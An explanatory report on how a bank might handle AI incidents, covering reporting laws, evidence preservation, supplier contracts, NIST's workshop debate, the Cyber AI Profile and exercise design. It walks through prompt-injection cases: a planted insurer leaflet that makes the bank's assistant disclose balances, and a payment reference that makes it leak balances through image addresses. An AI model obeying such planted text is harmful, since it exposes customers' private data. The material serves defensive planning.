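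The laws let a company report before it has all the facts. The GDPR requires approximate numbers where possible and lets a company send information in phases. The parent must state in its Form 8-K which required information it does not yet have, then file an amendment within four business days of obtaining it. When the count rises by 300,000 on Wednesday, the bank updates the reports it has already sent.

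A bank that kept no logs could truthfully say, "We have found no evidence that other customers were affected." Its notification should therefore say which records staff have searched and which they have not. *AI-IRS*, guidance from Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI), warns that companies that cannot see what an AI system did may also shut down more of it than they need to.

### Repairing the system without losing the evidence

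Engineers want to repair a system quickly, but regulators may later want to examine it as it was during the incident. For high-risk systems, Article 73(6) of the AI Act requires the provider to inform the authorities before any investigation that could alter evidence of what caused the incident.

This may cover repairs too, because the same paragraph, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes corrective action in the investigation. The bank should assume it does, since it only has to inform the authority, not wait for permission. It can describe the planned repair in its first report.

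The assistant is not a high-risk system, so take the credit model that rejects loans because of false merchant codes, and suppose that Article 73 applies to it. The bank could proceed as follows:

1. Stop using the model for decisions and have staff assess applications. The model's files remain as they were.
2. Copy and hash the weights, training snapshots, settings and logs.
3. Send the supervisor an initial report that includes the planned repair.
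4. Train and test a replacement on separate machines.
5. Put the replacement into service and keep the original isolated.

This lets the engineers work on the replacement while the supervisor examines the original. The bank will probably need the snapshots anyway, because Article 74 gives authorities full access to a high-risk system's training, validation and test data.

### Notice between the bank and its suppliers

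If the assistant's provider suffers a breach of the bank's customer data, the European Data Protection Board's guidelines treat the bank as aware once the provider has told it. A slow provider therefore doesn't use up the bank's 72 hours, but it leaves customers exposed for longer. If a subcontractor has 72 hours to warn the provider, and the provider has another 72 to warn the bank, six days may pass before the bank hears of the breach.

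The bank could ask for a limit of 12 hours at each step, which would reduce the total to one day. The limit should also cover suspected incidents, or the provider could wait until it was certain to warn the bank. Each warning should include the request numbers, model versions and times involved, so the bank can search its own logs. The contract should also let the bank give regulators the provider's name and technical evidence without asking first.

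The bank has to warn its suppliers in turn. It tells the insurer about the hostile leaflet, preferably by phone, since an attacker who broke into the insurer's website may also be reading its email. It also tells the provider which requests contained the leaflet's instructions. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend a channel through which outsiders can report incidents to a company. Their advice is mainly for organisations that train or test powerful agents, but it suits the bank, which learned of the leaflet from a customer. The bank could struggle to meet the 72-hour deadline if a customer's call waited in a complaints queue over a weekend.

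### What lawyers can keep confidential

Legal privilege lets a company withhold certain confidential communications with its lawyers from courts and opponents. Hengesbaugh recommends setting up privileged workflows for AI incidents as for other incidents. Privilege protects legal advice but not the underlying facts, so copying a lawyer into an email about a log does not make the log privileged.

The protection can also fail for reports that a company would have commissioned anyway. In 2020 an American court ordered Capital One to hand over an outside firm's report on its data breach, partly for that reason. A company should therefore keep its fact sheet separate from the lawyers' assessment of who might sue. Engineers should write the fact sheet assuming that a regulator will read it. The rules on privilege vary between countries, particularly for in-house lawyers, so a document protected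 in New York may not be protected in Brussels.

### Voluntary notices and attack indicators

The speakers' slides in NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguish formal reports to an authority from information sharing, which is ongoing and meant to help everyone prevent harm. Other banks may import the same insurer's leaflets, so they need the indicators before they need a full account of the incident.

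The bank could send them the leaflet's web address, its hash and a few distinctive sentences. The hash identifies only exact copies, so an attacker can defeat it by changing a comma. The sentences catch more versions, but they are also instructions that an AI assistant might follow if an analyst at another bank asked it to summarise the warning. The bank should put the sentences in a clearly labelled separate file and remove any customer data.

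A voluntary threat notice under DORA describes the threat, its possible effects, the thresholds it would have met and any indicators. If staff had found the leaflet before any customer saw another person's records, one of these notices would be suitable.

A US federal law gives companies some legal protection when they share cyber threat information. American Banker's *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule* reported in June 2026 that the law's latest extension would expire on 30 September. Before the New York bank shares indicators, the group's lawyers should check whether Congress has renewed the law.

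### Early reports and better ones

An early report is most useful when the recipient can act on it. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers of the most advanced AI systems notify government within 24 hours of discovering an incident, so that an agency can coordinate emergency containment. On a smaller scale, a supervisor that hears about the leaflet on Monday evening can warn other banks that night, but a complete account in October would come too late for that.

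Early reports can also be wrong. In a filing of 21 February 2024, which PLI reproduces, UnitedHealth wrote that it had identified a suspected "nation-state associated" attacker in the systems of its subsidiary Change Healthcare. UnitedHealth later attributed the attack to a criminal ransomware gang.

Later filings may add little. Debevoise's *Lessons Learned* (2025) describes an amendment by V.F. Corporation, a clothing company, that gave more detail about an incident but disclosed no further material effects. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) reports that amendments mostly confirmed that operations had resumed without material harm.

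American companies can use Item 8.01 of Form 8-K, which is for voluntary disclosures, to announce an incident before deciding whether it is material. Greenberg Traurig counted 41 companies that disclosed a new incident on the form between April 2024 and early 2025, and 26 of them used this item. Gerding (2024), then a senior SEC official, stressed that these companies must still decide on materiality without unreasonable delay.

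Banking groups want the SEC to abolish the mandatory filing. In a petition summarised in freewritings.law's *SIFMA and other industry groups petition SEC for rescission of cybersecurity disclosure* (2025), they argue that it leads to over-reporting, gives ransomware criminals leverage and discourages frank internal communication. According to American Banker, they consider confidential reports to bank regulators sufficient. Without the filing, investors would lose a guaranteed source of information about material attacks. The objections apply much less to confidential reports, which criminals cannot read and which do not move the share price.

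DORA's staged reports are a better compromise. According to a Council of the EU document, the first notice contains only the most important facts, and the European supervisors allowed more time for the later ones after companies commented on the draft. A bank that finds an incident never met the thresholds can also correct the false alarm by notifying its supervisor that it has reclassified the incident, according to Glama's copy of the rules on reporting forms.

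The bank should therefore send confidential notices early, even if they have large gaps, and take more care over public ones while still meeting the deadline. In both, it can safely include any times, effects and measures taken that a log supports. It should leave out guesses about who the attacker was, since neither the supervisor nor the customers need that on the first day.

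## Whether existing incident response is enough

The bank handled the planted leaflet through ordinary detection, containment and recovery, but it needed extra records and people, and a way to switch off one tool. Practitioners disagree about whether changes like these amount to a new discipline. Three of them spoke at NIST's workshop on 14 May 2026, and NIST has published abstracts of their talks.

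Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services (AWS) argued that responding to AI incidents involves the same planning cycle applied to new assets, people and kinds of failure, and is "not a new discipline". But he thought every phase needed rethinking. Recovery, for example, depends on machine-learning engineers who may never have taken part in incident response.

Kyriakos Lambros of Zenity rejected both the view that existing plans already cover AI and the view that companies should start again. Lambros would keep the cycle and repair one weakness in each phase. Besides containment, which has to limit what an agent is authorised to do, Lambros named these:

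- Detection: the warning signs move into the model's reasoning.
- Recovery: the company has to produce evidence for the people who govern the system, as well as repaired files.
- Forensics: the investigation collapses unless the company captured a "reproducibility envelope" beforehand, meaning a record of the conditions needed to replay the incident.

James Perry, who leads incident response at the security company CrowdStrike, made a stronger case for change. Perry described AI infrastructure as short-lived, complex and often unlogged, and argued that traditional methods do not suit it because they were designed for other systems. Perry's talk introduced a draft framework for investigating attacks on everything from hosted language models to agents.

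### Where the disagreement matters

All three papers recommend that companies prepare their evidence before an incident. A bank could follow this advice by logging full prompts, settings and model versions. None of the abstracts proposes replacing the whole incident response cycle, since Perry's criticism is mainly about how to investigate incidents.

Their differences affect what the bank buys and whom it employs. Saul's list of new records includes prompt logs, drift baselines and patterns of access to the retrieval index, most of which the bank can collect itself. If Lambros is right about detection, the bank also needs the model's reasoning, which the provider may not share. In that case, the bank would have to negotiate access or choose another model.

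Saul's account suggests that an incident can close once engineers have restored a sound model. Lambros would keep it open until the bank could also show who approved the repaired system and on what evidence. Perry's view implies that the bank needs specially trained investigators, or a contract with a firm that has them. CrowdStrike and Zenity sell help with the problems that Perry and Lambros describe, and AWS sells computing services to the customers Saul advises, so none of the three is neutral.

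Nelson, who co-wrote NIST's incident response guide, asked the workshop which example incidents would justify new guidance. The bank can apply this test by asking where a competent team with only an ordinary plan would go wrong:

- An intruder copies the classifier's weights from the bank's storage. The plan for stolen files works, although an engineer has to explain what a thief could do with the copy.
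- The insurer's leaflet makes the assistant reveal balances. The team would probably take the whole assistant offline, delete the leaflet and rebuild the index, which would destroy evidence.
- A supplier's employee plants false category codes. The team would correct the feed and close the incident, while v15 went on approving stolen cards.

The ordinary plan fails in the last two cases because it lacks a step, and adding that step would fix it. These cases support Saul and Lambros over those who want to write a new plan from scratch.

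People disagree partly because they have different incidents in mind. Bristows, a law firm, finds that the existing playbook covers most of the work of managing risks from agents. It cites a ransomware operation that exploited a flaw for which a patch had been available for more than a year, and a case in which the coding platform Replit had not separated its live data from its test data. Bristows considers the new elements to be the speed of events and the lack of a person directing every action. RockCyber objects that most playbooks assume a human attacker or malware using stolen credentials, whereas an agent has valid credentials and can do harm within its permissions. Both are right about their own cases. The weaknesses that let an agent in are often old, but a responder who looks only for stolen credentials will miss an agent that does harm with valid ones.

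The bank should therefore amend its existing plan and keep one response team. If it had separate teams for AI and ordinary incidents, someone would have to decide which team should handle a sudden rise in missed fraud before anyone knew the cause.

### NIST's two workstreams

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the US government told NIST to work with industry to include AI in response frameworks, best practices and the equipment that response teams carry to an incident. At the workshop, Raunak and Cihon proposed two workstreams, one to update cybersecurity response practices for attacks on AI and another to write recommendations for responding to misuse and malfunction, focusing on harm to national security and public safety.

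This is a compromise in the dispute over whether a separate discipline is needed. Ordinary incident response still covers attacks on a model, and harmful malfunctions get their own guidance. But responders may have to switch guides partway through, for example when a phone number the model seemed to have invented turns out to come from a payment reference planted by an attacker. The bank can avoid this by starting both guides with the same steps: saving the records, limiting the harm and naming an incident commander.

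NIST's later bulletin on the workshop adds new resources for model developers to the list of possible work. NIST also wants to clarify the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. That would help the bank more, because the bank relies on a provider for much of its evidence.

### The Cyber AI Profile

A NIST profile applies the general Cybersecurity Framework to one community or subject. The latest published draft of the AI profile, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), is dated 16 December 2025. It divides the subject into securing AI systems, using AI for defence and thwarting attackers who use AI. NIST planned to publish a fuller draft in 2026, but its project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still lists the status as reviewing comments. The new name follows the order to replace "AI" with "SI".

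The Profile keeps the framework's list of outcomes and adds priorities and advice to each. For example, a sample entry on credentials in NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026) adds, for securing AI systems, that a system may need its own identity so that staff can trace its actions. The entry's advice on thwarting attackers who use AI begins, "Standard cybersecurity practices apply."

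Commenters on the draft wanted more about agents. In May, NIST offered them a separate section on agents, additions to every entry, or changes only to the entries where agents matter most. This is a smaller version of the workshop's dispute. A separate section would be easier to find, but a responder reading the entry on credentials might never open it.

The draft may matter to the bank before it is final, because Crowell & Moring (2026), another law firm, thinks regulators and plaintiffs could come to treat it as a benchmark for diligence. The bank could note which entries its plan already meets, but it should not rebuild the plan around a draft. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists the Profile's stability over time and the need for consistent terms among the themes participants raised.

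### Guidance from industry and Japan

The framework from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2026) is the most practical of these documents for a company that needs a plan now. It adds machine-learning engineers to the response team and supplies sample playbooks for particular attacks, with containment measures that depend on the system's design. A company still has to add its own business owners, authorities and deadlines.

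The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) is more conceptual. It adds an "AI Incident Response System" to the existing process. The book focuses on how well a company can observe an AI system, which determines how well it can detect and analyse an incident, and how finely it can control the system, which determines how well it can contain the incident and recover.

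Whether staff can monitor a system and whether they can stop it give four combinations. The bank can do both with the fraud classifier, because it holds the records and can replace the model. The assistant's language model is easy to switch off but hard to monitor, and the Institute expects companies in that position to overreact. A system that staff can monitor but not stop has the opposite problem. A system that they can neither monitor nor stop is the most dangerous. The bank could use this grid to decide whether to buy better logs or finer controls next.

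The Institute describes detection, containment and recovery as phases of the current revision of SP 800-61, but NIST replaced that cycle of phases with six functions in 2025. Saul's abstract also uses the older phases. The difference matters little in practice, but a team that combines these documents has to match one set of headings to the other.

The Institute would also let AI work out the causes of an incident and limit the damage. In one of its hypothetical scenarios, software finds mislabelled training data and restores the model before any human intervenes. That would change the process far more than anything the three workshop speakers proposed. It would be a poor first step for the bank, because hostile text might fool the AI responder as well as the assistant.

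The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA lists ten practices for organisations that train or test powerful agents. The practices build on SP 800-61 and make reporting a separate stage, listed after recovery. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the guidance leaves victims exposed. One practice is to coordinate with affected parties, but that helps victims only if the agent's operator notices the incident and contacts them. If a developer's agent broke into a bank, the bank would have to rely on its own response plan.

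### How many companies have rehearsed

In a 2026 survey by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, 71% of organisations had not run any AI incident response exercises, 30% had not begun to address their response to AI incidents, and 3% had mature, formal runbooks (detailed playbooks) for them (Mascellino, 2026, *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds*).

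If both figures cover the same organisations, and none ran an exercise before starting to plan, then 41% (71 − 30) had started planning but never rehearsed. Their plans may range from a page of notes to a complete playbook. Of the security professionals surveyed, 60% had contributed to their organisation's AI policies, so writing policies is evidently more common than testing a response.

Mascellino gives neither the sample size nor the wording of the questions, and it is unclear whether the 71% covers only Europe, as the figures on cyberattacks do. Sampling error is probably a minor problem, since a random sample of just 400 would have a margin of about four percentage points. The definition of an AI exercise matters more. The article's examples are sensitive data exposed through AI systems, fraud and phishing that use AI, and misuse by employees. A company that had rehearsed a call from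 a cloned voice could therefore say it had run an AI exercise without ever having practised replacing a poisoned model. The share that has rehearsed an attack on a model is probably well below 29%.

Other evidence supports this but measures different things. In the 2020 interviews by Kumar and colleagues, most organisations lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. A 2024 Japanese survey cited by the Japan AI Safety Institute found that only a low percentage of small and medium-sized companies had emergency procedures for security incidents of any kind, so some of the AI gap may reflect a general lack of preparation. Hengesbaugh, a lawyer who advises on breaches, writes from experience, without giving a count, that many organisations have tested their cyber plans but few have updated them for AI.

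### Designing an exercise

In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator gradually reveals an invented incident and participants explain what they would do. This tests decisions with few resources, but a participant can say "I would check the log" without having access to it. In a hands-on drill, staff carry out the tasks on a test copy of the system. The bank needs some of each, because its response depends on both the authority to make decisions and access to records.

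Saul recommends holding tabletop exercises with machine-learning engineers and business owners, and separately having analysts retrieve the evidence for a simulated attack. To prepare, the bank can write what Saul calls a log source reference card, which links each business function to a question, a source and a search. For customer answers, the card might list "Which model wrote this answer?" as the question, the assistant's chat log as the source, and the request number as the search term.

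The organiser could then proceed as follows:

1. Choose a threat from the threat table and assume that one control has failed.
2. Plant the evidence in a test copy of the logs, and keep an answer key.
3. Invite the commander, an engineer, a lawyer, the business owner and, if possible, somebody from the provider.
4. Write timed messages, including one that is true but unhelpful.
5. Have an observer who is not playing record the times.
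6. Give every failure an owner, and repeat the failed task within a month.

Suppose an app update has accidentally turned off the filter on outside images. A hostile payment reference makes the assistant put a customer's balance into the address of an image on an attacker's site, and the app sends the balance there when it tries to load the image. The bank is also testing a new model version on half of its chats, so nobody can guess which version wrote a given answer. The organiser plants 40 chats in which the balance is leaked this way.

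| Time | Message from the facilitator | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | A customer sends a screenshot of a broken image, with a balance in its address | Whether staff treat a complaint as an incident |
| 09:20 | The provider reports no faults in either model version | Whether the team can find the version in its own log |
| 09:40 | The engineer who usually disables tools does not answer the phone | Deputies and their access |
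| 09:50 | The head of customer service objects that 3,000 customers an hour use the account tool | Whether the responder uses the authority the bank has already given |
| 10:30 | An analyst notices the same image site in other answers | Whether the team can list the affected customers |
| 11:15 | An engineer discovers a 40-minute gap in the log | How the team reports an uncertain number |
| 11:45 | A journalist asks how many customers the leak affects | Whether everyone uses the same facts |
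| 12:30 | The exercise ends | – |

The observer times four tasks. These targets are only starting points, which the bank should adjust after its first attempt.

| Task | Clock starts | Clock stops | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the model version | The screenshot arrives | An engineer shows the log entry for that answer | 15 minutes |
| Disable the account tool | Somebody declares an incident | A test request fails, and the rest of the app still works | 10 minutes |
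| List the affected data | Somebody declares an incident | The team hands over a list of customers and what leaked about each | 2 hours |
| Reach a reporting decision | The team confirms that a balance left the bank | A named person records a decision and a reason for each law | 2 hours |

Scoring only speed would reward a careless list. If the team names 45 customers and 36 of them are among the 40 in the answer key, it has found 90% of the victims, but 20% of its list is wrong. The bank would send nine people a needless warning and leave four victims without one. Because of the log gap, the team should also describe its total as a minimum.

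The bank should run another exercise in which the broken image is a harmless logo. A team that always shuts everything down would do well in the leak exercise but badly in this one. The organiser can also withhold the cause from participants, since nobody will tell them in a real incident whether they face an attack.

### Do AI-specific playbooks improve outcomes?

There seems to be no study comparing the results of teams with and without an AI-specific playbook. The nearest evidence is Saul's observation that the customers who respond fastest to AI incidents had prepared their machine identity inventories, logs and containment decisions. Saul sees many real incidents but gives no numbers, and companies that prepare well for AI probably have better security teams in other respects.

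The bank does not need a study to justify an exercise. If nobody can disable the account tool by noon, the bank has found a fault that it can fix that week. Showing that a particular playbook makes responses faster is much harder. Researchers could give one group of teams an ordinary plan and another group an AI playbook, then run the same scenario with both. The number of teams needed in each group is roughly

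n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / δ²

where σ is the typical spread in times between teams and δ is the improvement that researchers want to detect. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement at the usual 5% significance level. If times vary by 30 minutes and the playbook saves 20, each group needs about 36 teams. No single bank has 72 response teams, but an industry body or a supervisor could recruit them.

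*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), a field-wide research agenda, drew on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and specialists. The participants ranked incident response frameworks and playbooks third for cost-effectiveness, although the subject did not make their top ten for importance. The ranking reflects what experts expect, and nobody has measured the benefit. Several of the researchers work for companies that could profit from the agenda, which they disclose, and independent reviewers checked the recommendations for bias. Specifications for red-teaming, a service that one of those companies sells, ranked second for cost-effectiveness.

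The agenda calls for coordinated playbooks that fit AI supply chains, and these playbooks are the hardest to test. The bank can time its own staff, but it cannot find out on its own whether the provider would preserve records within four hours while a hundred other customers were asking it to do the same. A joint exercise with the provider and several banks would show this.

Better records of real incidents would help too. Sharing information about them ranked second for importance in the agenda and sixth for cost-effectiveness. Violet Turri of Carnegie Mellon University compared AI incident records with those in aviation and cybersecurity and found that the AI records often rely on second-hand accounts and lack details about the systems involved. In the abstract that NIST published, Turri recommends a federal database with mandatory disclosure and a way to submit reports confidentially.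 If those reports included the four times from the exercise and whether the company had rehearsed, researchers could begin to compare prepared and unprepared teams in real incidents.
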